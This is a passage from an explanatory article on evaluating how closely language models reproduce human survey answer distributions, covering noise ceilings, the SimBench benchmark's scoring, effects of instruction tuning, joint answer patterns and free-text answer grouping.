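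Using the correlation r between two halves of the human sample as the upper limit for the model sets that limit too low, because both halves contain noise and a perfect prediction wouldn't. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the full sample is about 2r/(1 + r). A perfect prediction's correlation with the full sample would be about the square root of that reliability.

| Groups compared | Two human halves | Perfect prediction (approximate) | GPT-4.1 |
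|---|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Black and White residents | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

On employment, the model predicts half the sample about as well as the other half does, as Bafna and colleagues conclude, but it still has considerable room for improvement. On ideology, the low human figure shows that these questions, many of them about local matters such as shops and travel, barely separated conservatives from liberals, so the model's failure is weak evidence that it misunderstands politics. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) projects its half-sample correlations to the full sample in this way and reports an average ceiling of 0.90, which means that about a fifth of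 the variation between societies in its survey averages was noise.

Once researchers know the noise level, they can report just the error above it. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) estimates the noise level from 1,000 pairs of human resamples. It reports that a training method removed 83% of an untrained model's Jensen–Shannon divergence above that level, and that the rest was still measurable.

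A noise level shows whether there is a gap but not whether it is big. The most intuitive way to judge its size is to compare it with the distance between two human groups, as OpinionQA does with Democrats and Republicans. That distance needs the same care, because small groups look further apart than they are, which makes the model's distance seem small by comparison. Hu and colleagues limited their tests of specific groups to five large surveys because the other 15 data sets had too few participants per group.

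### When two measures disagree about 20 people

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, could imitate 20 practitioners' answers to a survey about computer security alarms. The models were close to the practitioners by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most of the models were far from them by chi-squared. The ranking of the models also differed between the two measures.

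The chi-squared figure here is a distance rather than a test, and takes no account of the number of respondents:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σᵥ (P(v) − Q(v))² / Q(v)

P is the model's distribution and Q is the practitioners'. Dividing by Q greatly magnifies errors on rare answers, and the paper attributes the disagreement between the scores to models that had the right general shape but gave rare answers too often. Suppose 12, 7 and 1 of the 20 people choose three options, and a model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The study reports 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.96 here, and 1/(1 + χ²), which is 0.68. About 95% of the χ² comes from the option that one person chose. The scores also use different scales, so part of the difference would appear even without rare answers.

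Giarimpampa and colleagues ran each model ten times, got nearly the same distributions, and concluded that the mismatch is systematic. Repeated runs rule out chance in the model's answers, but the practitioners' answers come from only 20 people. In the example, even if the population agreed exactly with the model, a sample would differ from the model by at least this much about a quarter of the time. If one of the 12 people had chosen the rare option instead, the chi-squared score would have risen from 0.68 to 0.90.

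## SimBench: one score across 20 datasets

Most of the studies so far use one kind of question and their own distance measure, so their figures are hard to compare. SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, puts 20 existing datasets into one multiple-choice format and scores every model on the same scale. The researchers tested 45 models, the newest from 2025.

### What the benchmark contains

The datasets include OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and other opinion surveys from Europe, Africa and Latin America. The rest cover other kinds of behaviour, such as rating jokes, taking personality tests, choosing between gambling machines, deciding whom a self-driving car should kill and answering general knowledge questions. For the knowledge questions, a model has to predict how many people will choose each answer, including the wrong ones. The participants came from more than 130 countries, but the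 models receive every question in English.

SimBench has two sets of test cases. The population set has 7,167 cases, with at most 500 from any dataset. In each, the model has to predict the answers of everyone who took part. The prompt describes these people only briefly, for instance as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The group set has 6,343 cases, each about people who share an attribute such as age or religion. These cases come only from OpinionQA, the European Social Survey, Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP).

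A model's overall score is the average over all these cases, which gives some datasets far more influence than others. The five surveys in the group set also supply 2,500 of the population cases, so they account for about two thirds of the total. A dataset on the classic trolley problem supplies 15 cases. The overall score therefore mainly measures how well a model predicts opinion surveys.

The number of human responses per case also varies. The self-driving car questions have about 4,600 responses each, but the gambling questions have 17 on average and a number-guessing task has 10. With 10 people, even a perfect prediction for an evenly divided yes-or-no question would miss the recorded answers by 0.12 on average. The score doesn't subtract this noise, so no model could reach 100 on those datasets.

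### How the score works

The score for one test case is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / average TV(people, uniform baseline))

TV is total variation distance, and the average in the denominator covers all cases in the same dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100. A model scores 0 if it is as far from the human answers as the uniform baseline is on average, and below 0 if it is further away.

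Suppose a dataset has three yes-or-no questions:

| People's answers | Baseline's distance | Model's prediction | Model's distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.45 | 85/15 | 0.10 | 60 |
| 75/25 | 0.25 | 70/30 | 0.05 | 80 |
| 55/45 | 0.05 | 65/35 | 0.10 | 60 |

The baseline's average distance is 0.25. On the first question, the model's distance is 0.10, so its score is 100 × (1 − 0.10/0.25) = 60. Its average score over the three questions is 67.

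Averaging the baseline's distance over the dataset avoids two problems that would arise from dividing by its distance on each question separately. The first question would score 78 and the third −100, although the model is ten percentage points out on both. And if people were split exactly 50/50 on a question, the denominator would be zero and the score undefined.

The drawback is that a score of zero no longer has a fixed meaning for a single question. The uniform baseline scores −80, 0 and 80 on these three questions, and only its average over the dataset is sure to be zero. A high score on one question can therefore just mean that people were evenly divided on it.

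The denominator also differs between datasets, so the same reduction in distance adds more points in some than in others. If the baseline's average distance is 0.2, reducing a model's distance by 0.01 adds 5 points. If it is 0.5, the same reduction adds 2. A model can therefore have a negative overall score even when its average distance is smaller than the baseline's. For example, a model with distances of 0.25 and 0.40 on two equally large datasets with those baselines has an average distance of 0.325, compared with the baseline's 0.35, but its scores are −25 and 20, which average to −2.5.

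In the results, ten models scored below zero, and the paper describes their predictions as further from people's answers than a uniform guess. But three of the ten had a smaller average distance than the baseline's 0.348. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, had an average distance of 0.317 and a score of −0.15.

Hu and colleagues chose the uniform baseline because it represents no knowledge. They could have used the most common answer instead, but that already contains information about people, so a score of zero would no longer mean a complete lack of skill. The uniform baseline makes zero easy to interpret but also very easy to beat.

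### How the models did

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8. Its average total variation distance was 0.191, so about a fifth of its predicted answers would have to move to other options to match people's. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 34.5, and most of the 45 models scored below 20. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9.

The best model's score of 40.8 means that it removed about 40% of the baseline's error. The paper adds that the model's predictions remain closer to a uniform distribution than to people's answers, but this doesn't follow from the score, which doesn't measure the distance between the model and the uniform baseline. Suppose people split 70/30 on a question and a model predicts 82/18. The model's distance from people's answers is 0.12 and the baseline's is 0.20, so the model scores 40. But the model's distance from uniform is 0.32, so its prediction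 is closer to people's answers.

Scores generally rose with model size. The tuned Llama 3.1 models scored −0.2, 16.6 and 28.4 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, gaining roughly 15 to 18 points for each tenfold increase. But the tuned Gemma 3 model did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion, and the base version of Llama 3.1 scored lower at 70 billion than at 8 billion. Size also affected whether tuning helped. Tuning raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B from 13.3 to 27.6 but lowered that of OLMo-2-7B from 2.6 to −21.4.

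More reasoning made little difference, changing the score by less than 1.5 points in either direction. Hu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that reasoning step by step makes a model's predictions too rational, since people often answer by rules of thumb.

SimBench also compares eight models' scores with their results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. This fits the idea that predicting people's answers depends on broad knowledge. But with only eight models, the 95% intervals are wide, about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and −0.34 to 0.88 for mathematics, so the mathematics correlation could be nearly as high as the other.

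Some datasets were much harder than others. The leading models did best on ordinary survey questions, with scores of up to about 60 on OpinionQA, and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. The paper interprets this as a sign that models reproduce people's stated values better than their choices. Noise may explain part of the lower scores on the gambles, which have few responses per question, but not the lower scores on the self-driving car dilemmas.

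Even the best models often did worse than the uniform baseline on questions about conspiracy theories, manipulating other people and how funny a joke is. The paper suggests that developers' safety training discourages models from simulating views that conflict with that training. This explanation is plausible for conspiracy theories and manipulation but less obvious for jokes, since a model can estimate how many people would laugh at a joke without expressing an objectionable view.

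### Specific groups

For five of the best models, Hu and colleagues compared the score for a specific group with the score for the general population on the same question. Every model did worse on average when simulating a group, by between 1.3 and 4.6 points. The loss varied more with the attribute that defined the group:

| Attribute | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | 9.9 |
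| Political affiliation or ideology | 5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | 4.8 |
| Income or social standing | 4.5 |
| Urban or rural home | 3.2 |
| Employment | 3.0 |
| Marital status | 1.8 |
| Age | 1.5 |
| Gender | 1.2 |

These losses are fairly small in terms of answers. The baseline's average distance in the group set is 0.362, so a loss of 9.9 points adds about 0.036 to the total variation distance. Another 3.6% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the human distribution. For gender, the share is less than half a percent.

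The researchers deliberately picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so they caution that the losses are probably an upper limit. On a typical question, a group's answers are closer to the general population's, so a model that ignored the group description would lose less.

The group and population sets have to be compared on the same questions, because the group set contains only opinion surveys, which are the easiest datasets for these models. Comparing the raw distances instead seems to reverse the result, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average distance was 0.183 in the group set and 0.197 in the population set.

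### Tuning helps where people agree

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the effect of instruction tuning on the score depends on how much people agree. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers, which is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if the answers are evenly split. On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as entropy rose and disappeared at around 0.8, equivalent to a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question. On the most divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

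The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, which leaves out most of the variation between individual questions. In a regression on single questions, entropy, dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variation in distance. Even so, as people's answers went from complete agreement to an even split, the distance from people fell by 0.25 for base models and rose by 0.10 for tuned ones.

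The paper explains this by the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises. Training a base model to predict text minimises the divergence from the data to the model, so the model has to give some probability to every answer in the data. Tuning with human feedback minimises the divergence from the model to a target distribution, which can be fairly low even if the model always gives one popular answer. If the target were the group's answers to the safety question, always answering "very safe" would give a divergence of 0.92 nats from the model to the group, but an infinite divergence from the group to the model.

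This can't be the whole explanation, because both divergences are zero when the model matches its target exactly. A flexible enough model would collapse only if the target gave some answers much higher probability than others. The argument is also about the answers a model gives, while SimBench scores the percentages that tuned models write out. Those percentages can be accurate even if the model's answers have collapsed.

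### Two opposing effects of tuning

If tuning makes predictions too narrow, it is odd that the best scores all belong to tuned models. Hu and colleagues address this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable is the entropy of the model's predictions. They fitted two regressions, both with controls for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of people's answers:

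prediction entropy = a × tuned + controls

score = c × tuned + b × prediction entropy + controls

"Tuned" is 1 for tuned models and 0 for base models. The estimate of a was −0.11, so tuning made predictions narrower. The estimate of b was 15.6, so more even predictions went with higher scores. Multiplying the unrounded estimates gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points. The direct effect, c, was +6.46 points, so the total effect was +4.72 points. The paper attributes the direct effect mainly to tuned models being better at following instructions and playing the person described.

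One reason for caution is that the direct effect of 6.46 points includes any benefit from using stated percentages for tuned models and token probabilities for base models.

The second is that the analysis assumes that making predictions more even raises the score by the same amount on every question, which contradicts the entropy finding. If people split 95/5, a model that predicts 90/10 would do worse by moving towards 50/50. The estimate of −1.74 averages over questions where narrower predictions raise the score and questions where they lower it, so they probably lower the score more than this on divided questions.

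### Training on human behaviour

Training models on human behaviour may avoid some of this damage. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had trained on psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. Centaur did better than the tuned version on questions where people disagreed, but worse where they agreed. Hu and colleagues suggest that future models could combine the two kinds of training.

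Later results support the idea that such training restores variety. In the Baltimore survey by Bafna and colleagues, the average variance was 0.10 for people's answers, 0.06 for GPT-4.1's simulated answers, and 0.09 for each of two versions of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier human answers. When questions were ranked by average answer, the trained versions matched the human ranking about as well as the original did. When questions were ranked by variance, they matched it better. Their answer distributions still differed significantly from people's on almost every question.

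In simulated experiments, answers that vary too little also inflate effect sizes. Researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation. If a model gets the averages right but halves the standard deviation, d doubles. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron partly on invented respondents whose answers match the published averages and standard deviations of real experiments. On 25 effects from experiments it hadn't trained on, Chiron's average error in d was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general models.

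*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that specialised models trained on behaviour did well at matching the distribution of a population's answers, but leading general models were best at predicting individuals.

### Reconciling SimBench with the census study

Models with near-uniform answers appear closest to divided groups, and models that always give one answer appear closest to united ones, as the section on the census test explained. The same arithmetic explains much of SimBench's entropy finding. The table shows the SimBench scores of two very simple models on the three-question dataset from earlier.

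| People's answers | Normalised entropy | Always predicts 50/50 | Always predicts 100% for the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.29 | −80 | 80 |
| 75/25 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 55/45 | 0.99 | 80 | −80 |

The scores of SimBench's base models resemble those in the first column, and the scores of its tuned models are closer to those in the second. Real models are much less extreme than the two columns, so the gain from tuning was at most 40 points.

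The two simple models do equally well when 75% of people agree, at an entropy of 0.81. In SimBench, the gain from tuning also disappeared at around 0.8. The match is partly luck, since many SimBench questions have more than two options and tuned models rarely predict 100% for one of them. Still, the calculation shows that a crossover should occur somewhere simply because one kind of model spreads its predictions more than the other.

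It also means the average benefit of tuning depends on the mix of questions. Both simple models average 0 on the three questions. If the dataset had a second question with a 95/5 split, the 50/50 model would still average 0, but the majority model would average 33. A benchmark with many questions on which people agree therefore favours tuned models, and one with questions chosen to be contentious favours base models. SimBench's overall gain of 4.72 points applies to its own mix, so the scores at each level of entropy are more useful for predicting how tuning would affect a different survey.

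### Results for models from 2026

The closest evidence on newer models comes from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, who tested sixteen models on 961 older survey questions. All but 21 of the questions come from six of SimBench's datasets. As in SimBench, most of the models state what percentage of a population would choose each option, but the measure is different:

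worth = average of Σᵥ P(v)(1 − P(v)) / average of Σᵥ (P(v) − Q(v))²

P is the population's distribution and Q is the model's. The numerator is the expected squared error from asking one random person, and the denominator is the model's squared error. A model worth 20 people is as accurate on average as a poll of 20 random people. On the safety question alone, the narrow model from the first section would be worth 0.70/0.36, or about 2 people.

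| Questions | Uniform baseline | GPT-6-astra | Claude-Fable-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 3.0 | 38 | 79 |
| European Social Survey | 7.3 | 36 | 45 |
| ISSP | 5.1 | 25 | 27 |
| Latinobarómetro | 5.5 | 17 | 17 |
| Afrobarometer | 3.5 | 16 | 17 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 3.5 | 12 | 13 |
| All 961 older questions | 4.4 | 21 | 23 |
| 250 questions from late 2026 polls | 5.4 | 35 | 49 |

Worth is inversely proportional to squared error, so Claude-Fable-5.2's typical error is √(4.4/23.2), or 44%, of the baseline's on the older questions and 33% on the 2026 polls. SimBench's scoring method would turn these errors into scores of about 56 and 67. These scores aren't directly comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40.8, because squaring gives large errors more weight and the test that produced them includes no gambles, jokes or moral dilemmas. That test also included none of SimBench's 45 models, so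 the size of the improvement since 2025 is uncertain.

Memorised results may explain some of the high figures. Claude-Fable-5.2 was worth 345 people on the other 21 questions, which came from the widely cited American General Social Survey. Hu and colleagues argued that memorisation was unlikely to affect SimBench much, partly because the best models scored only about 60 on OpinionQA, but that argument is weaker for newer models. The late 2026 polls avoid the problem because they took place after the models were trained, and the models' ranking on them was almost the same. The models were worth more people on these polls because of the choice of countries, mainly the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better.

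The same study shows that a uniform baseline is easy to beat. Copying another population's answer to the same question was worth 10 people, while the five open models were worth 6 to 8. All five beat the uniform baseline's 4.4, so they would all have positive scores on a scale like SimBench's. The three smallest were worth only between 1 and 4 before the researchers adjusted their token probabilities using other survey data.

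A model's average score is also a poor guide to its accuracy on any one question. Claude-Fable-5.2 did better than its average worth of 23 on about three quarters of the questions, but the worst tenth accounted for half of its total squared error. Combining all sixteen models raised the worth only to 25, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When Claude-Fable-5.2 was off by more than five percentage points on an answer, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

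Bang and colleagues also tested groups, using weekly American polls. For broad groups such as men and women, using the whole public's answers as the prediction was as accurate as polling 179 members of the group. The best model was as accurate as polling 34 members when it saw no poll results. Men and women usually answer so much like the public as a whole that a model can lose little accuracy on them, as in SimBench, without knowing how they differ.

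## Comparing how answers to different questions go together

Like most of the measures covered so far, SimBench scores each question separately, so its scores don't depend on which answers come from the same person. Suppose a poll has two yes-or-no questions. The public splits 50/50 on each, and each person gives the same answer to both. A model also splits 50/50 on each, but its answer to one is unrelated to its answer to the other.

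| Answers | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, then no | 0% | 25% |
| No, then yes | 0% | 25% |
| No to both | 50% | 25% |

The distance is zero on each question, so the average divergence is zero too. But the joint distributions, the shares of respondents who give each combination of answers, are different. Half of the model's pairs of answers would have to change to match people's, so the total variation distance is 0.5. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* gives a more extreme example, in which one population always gives the same answer to both questions and the other always gives opposite answers. Answers to each question still split 50/50, but the populations have no combination in common, so the total variation distance is 1.

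The joint distance is at least as large as the distance on any single question, because looking at one question merges all the combinations of answers that share an answer to it, and merging never increases total variation. However, a small average divergence across questions is weak evidence that the joint distance is small.

### How much single questions leave open

If 40% of people have one kind of debt and 50% have another, the share with both could be anything from 0 to 40%. For any two shares p and q, the limits are

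max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(p, q)

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, apply these limits to a 2019 Pew poll. Given the shares of people with credit-card debt and with a car loan, between 0 and 40.6% could have had both, and 28.0% actually did. They then simulated a population using Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Only 16.1% of that population had both debts.

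They also measured total variation on pairs of questions. They took the shares for the first question from Pew's data, so nearly all of the error comes from the second question and its connection to the first. In the top two rows, the first question was about owning a savings account, and in the others it was about race relations in 2050.

| Second question | Distance on that question alone | Joint distance, answers unrelated | Joint distance, model sees first answer |
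|---|---|---|---|
| Has a retirement account | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.047 |
| Has debt from medical bills | 0.020 | 0.081 | 0.040 |
| Public education in 2050 | 0.160 | 0.234 | 0.120 |
| Political division in 2050 | 0.067 | 0.175 | 0.042 |

Jev was off by only two percentage points on medical debt, but treating the two answers as unrelated made the joint distance four times as large. Showing Jev the first answer reduced the joint distance for all four pairs.

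It didn't help everywhere. Jev greatly exaggerated the difference between men who said that traditional values described them well and other men. In the first group, 56% considered men and women similar in their workplace abilities, but Jev predicted 16%. Among other men, 78% did, and Jev predicted 81%.

The order of the questions also mattered. If Jev's probabilities described one consistent population, generating the car loan before the credit-card debt would produce the same mix of combinations as the reverse order. But the total variation between the two simulated populations was 0.088, so at least one of them must be 0.044 or more from the real population. Researchers can run this check without any human data, but it doesn't show which order is better.

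### Fine-tuning against persona prompting

Williams and colleagues tested whether a method that better matches human answers on single questions also better matches how people's answers to different questions go together. They compared two ways of steering Phi-3-mini. OpinionGPT adds a small set of parameters for each demographic group, trained on posts from a Reddit forum such as AskAGerman or AskConservatives. Persona prompting leaves the model unchanged and tells it to answer as a member of the group. The ten groups were men, women, liberals, conservatives, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and Middle Easterners. For each group, each version answered each of 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

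On single questions, the average distance from people's answers, using the mix of Wasserstein and total variation described in the first section, was 0.198 for OpinionGPT and 0.219 for persona prompting. OpinionGPT was closer for eight of the ten groups. With persona prompting, the model gave the same answer all 500 times on 6 to 17 questions, depending on the group, compared with 0 to 7 for OpinionGPT. But OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than people's.

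The researchers calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 ordered questions, then correlated the ten averages for each question with the ten for every other question. If groups that value religion more also tend to value obedience more, those two questions have a positive correlation. This produces 15,225 correlations for people and the same number for each version of the model. The correlation between the human and model lists shows whether the same pairs of questions go together in both. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference between a human correlation and the model's.

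The researchers repeated the comparison for 12 broad topics, after averaging the questions within each topic. They also calculated a lower reference point by shuffling the groups' averages separately for each question, which removes any connection between questions, and an upper one by comparing two random halves of the human respondents.

| | Pattern match, questions | RMSE, questions | Pattern match, topics | RMSE, topics |
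|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two human halves | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Persona prompting reproduced the pattern somewhat better, although it had done worse on single questions. However, the fine-tuned OpinionGPT had a lower RMSE at the question level. Neither came close to the human pattern. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separate parameters let the groups diverge, while persona prompting uses one model for all of them, but they didn't test this.

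The RMSE of the shuffled averages, 0.849, lets us estimate a third reference point, the RMSE of a model with no correlations at all. Correlations between randomly ordered sets of ten numbers have a variance of 1/9. Subtracting that from 0.849² and taking the square root gives about 0.78, which is the typical size of the human correlations and therefore the RMSE of such a model. Both methods were only moderately better than that.

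These are correlations between groups, not between individuals. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another say yes to each of two questions, and everyone gives the same answer to both. A model could match these percentages, and therefore the correlation between groups, even if its answers to the two questions were unrelated within each group. In the first group, 64% of its simulated members would then say yes to both questions, compared with 80% of the real members, and the joint total variation would be 0.32. In this study, the model answered every question in a separate prompt, so no simulated respondent answered two questions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this method loses information and suggest showing the model its earlier answers instead.

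Ten groups is also a very small sample. The match of 0.999 between the two halves of the human data shows that the correlations would hardly change with other respondents from the same groups, but they could change considerably with other groups.

### Correlations between individual respondents

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, did compare correlations across individuals. They gave models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and position, and asked the models to answer 68 questions about work as each employee. They tested 47 models that write text, which answered all the questions in one reply, so later answers could depend on earlier ones. They also tested 14 models that, like Jev, return separate probabilities for each question.

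The table compares the results with the answers of 263 employees, including those 100. The single-question score is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the pattern score is the correlation between the human and model lists of correlations.

| Source of answers | Single-question score | Pattern score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Separate random draws from the human shares | 0.99 | 0.00 |
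| Median of the 47 text models | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Jev, average answer rounded to an option | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Jev, random draws from its probabilities | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Drawing each answer separately from the human shares gives almost perfect results on single questions but reproduces none of the connections between answers. The two Jev rows show a milder version of this problem. Both use the same probabilities, but drawing answers at random improves the single-question score and halves the pattern score. A researcher who compared these two methods by average divergence alone would choose random drawing, even though it loses more of the connections between answers.

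The pattern score doesn't change if every correlation becomes stronger by the same factor, so it can't detect that kind of difference. The average correlation between two questions was 0.22 for the 263 employees and 0.36 for the median text model. Simulated employees who were positive about one aspect of work were too likely to be positive about the others.

Training on whole questionnaires can help. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* tested several methods on a survey of teachers in countries that were not in the training data. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B. In the last column, each combination of answers to a set of related questions counts as one outcome.

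| Training | Jensen–Shannon, single questions | Jensen–Shannon, combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.069 | 0.309 |
| One question at a time | 0.012 | 0.150 |
| Questions in a fixed order, with earlier answers shown | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| Combined method | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The combined method trains one model on single questions to learn how common each answer is, and another on complete questionnaires to learn which answers go together. The second model generates 16 complete questionnaires for each respondent. A program then adjusts the questionnaires' weights until the share of each answer matches the first model's estimate. It doesn't change any answers, so each questionnaire keeps its original combination.

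### Gaussian distances between value scores

Another approach is to reduce the questionnaire to a few scores and compare their joint distributions. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted answers to 242 World Values Survey questions into scores on ten values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as power, security and tradition. They did this for about 95,000 people and 106 models, then treated the scores of each country and each model as a Gaussian distribution, a ten-dimensional bell curve.

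A Gaussian distribution depends only on its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each score and the covariance of each pair. The researchers used the 2-Wasserstein distance, which squares how far each point has to move, averages the squares and takes the square root. For Gaussians it has an exact formula:

W₂² = ‖μ_m − μ_h‖² + Tr( Σ_m + Σ_h − 2(Σ_m^½ Σ_h Σ_m^½)^½ )

Here m is the model, h is the human group, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures the shift in mean, and the second measures differences in spread and in how the scores go together. With one score, the formula reduces to (μ_m − μ_h)² + (σ_m − σ_h)², where σ is the standard deviation.

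Most models were further from their closest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). The shift in mean accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance, so before squaring it was about 3.4 times as large as the other component.

A small second term doesn't show that a model gets the connections between values right. Suppose two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 in people. If a model had the same means and standard deviations but no correlation, the W₂ distance between the model and people would be only 0.37. Moving the mean of one score by 0.37 would produce the same distance, so losing a moderate correlation completely can look minor next to a shift in mean.

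The spreads are also hard to compare. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less than any country's population, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a narrow core of values. But the human spread is between people, while each model's spread appears to be between 625 situations described in the prompt, such as different levels of economic pressure. The scoring formula also averages over the model's possible answers to each question, which removes some variation before the comparison.

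The Gaussian assumption ignores everything about a distribution except its means and covariances. If half of a population scores −1 on a value and half scores 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A model whose scores follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has a Gaussian distance of zero from that population, although the true 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.64. The formula therefore can't be used to distinguish a population split into two opposing groups from one gathered around the middle. This matters less for the paper's main result, since a shift in mean is real whatever the shape of the distribution.

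### Why studies settle for correlations

The number of possible combinations of answers grows exponentially with the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, and ten questions with four options have more than a million. Sampling error grows too. With 1,000 respondents, even a perfect model would have an average total variation of about 0.013 on one evenly divided yes-or-no question, and about 0.38 on the joint distribution of ten such questions if all combinations were equally common. Reducing the 0.38 to 0.013 would take about a million respondents. Real answers cluster, which lowers these figures, but no survey is large enough to estimate the joint distribution of 193 questions.

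Correlations need far less data, because ten questions have only 45 pairs and everyone who answers both questions in a pair contributes to its correlation. With 1,000 people, the standard error of each correlation is at most about 0.03. A hundred people are still too few for fine comparisons. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used only their 100 profiled employees as the reference, a second sample of 100 real employees had an average pattern score of 0.73, below the best models' 0.78.

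Some published data don't allow even this. GlobalOpinionQA gives only the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer to a question, so readers can't tell which answers came from the same person.

Correlations also miss connections that involve more than two questions. Suppose the answers to two yes-or-no questions are evenly split and unrelated, and people say yes to a third exactly when their first two answers match. All the correlations are zero, yet only four of the eight combinations of answers occur. A model that answered all three questions at random would match every share and every correlation, but its total variation distance from the population would be 0.5.

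Researchers can avoid estimating the share of each combination of answers by training a classifier to distinguish real questionnaires from simulated ones, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with census forms. The classifier's accuracy on new forms sets a lower limit on the joint total variation. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

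## Comparing answers written in free text

Multiple-choice answers are already sorted into categories, but when people and models write in their own words, almost no two answers are identical. If 100 people and 100 runs of a model produce 200 different sentences, the total variation distance between the two sets is 1, the maximum, even if every sentence expresses the same opinion. Researchers therefore need an explicit evaluation function to group, label or score the texts before they compute a distance, and the result depends partly on that function.

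### Grouping short answers

The simplest free-text answers are a word or two long. On the American game show *Family Feud*, contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. When 100 people were asked to name something to read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo used 8,714 such questions to train and test Llama-3.2 1B, a small tuned model. Jo trained it on the share of people who gave each answer for a tenth of the questions, used another tenth to choose the settings, and tested it on the rest.

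Jo measured the model's answers in two ways. The first was to calculate the probability of each answer on the human list by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The untrained model gave the listed answers almost no probability, yet its total variation distance was only about 0.5, because the calculation counts the human answers that the model misses but ignores the model's answers that no human gave. With an extra category for all other answers, the distance would be close to 1. The trained model's distance of 0.45 is too low for the same reason.

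The second method uses the human list only after the model has answered. The model generates 100 answers, and a program converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program groups answers whose embeddings are close together, matches each group to a human answer if one is close enough, and adds up the probabilities within each group. By this method, training reduced the average total variation distance by 7 points, to 0.67, on the test questions. The untrained model gave no matching answer on about 30% of questions, and the trained model on about 20%. Chance in the human sample explains little of the remaining distance, since a perfect match would average only about 0.06 on the question about reading.

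The threshold for grouping answers could matter more. Jo set it at a cosine distance of 0.65, which is loose enough that it might put magazines and newspapers in one group. If the program then matched that group to magazines, a model that gave exactly the human answers would appear to answer magazines 92% of the time and newspapers never, a total variation distance of 0.43 from the human answers. Merging options can't increase total variation when the model and human answers are both merged, but here the human answers stay separate. A strict threshold, on the other hand, treats synonyms as different answers. Jo reports only one threshold, so it is unclear how much of the 0.67 depends on it.

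Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning the answer format. The program cut off every answer after eight tokens, which penalises a chatbot that starts with a full sentence. Training taught the model to give a short answer and stop.

### Side effects of training on human answers

Jo also trained the same model on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, which reduced the average Wasserstein distance on test questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Without training, using the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance.

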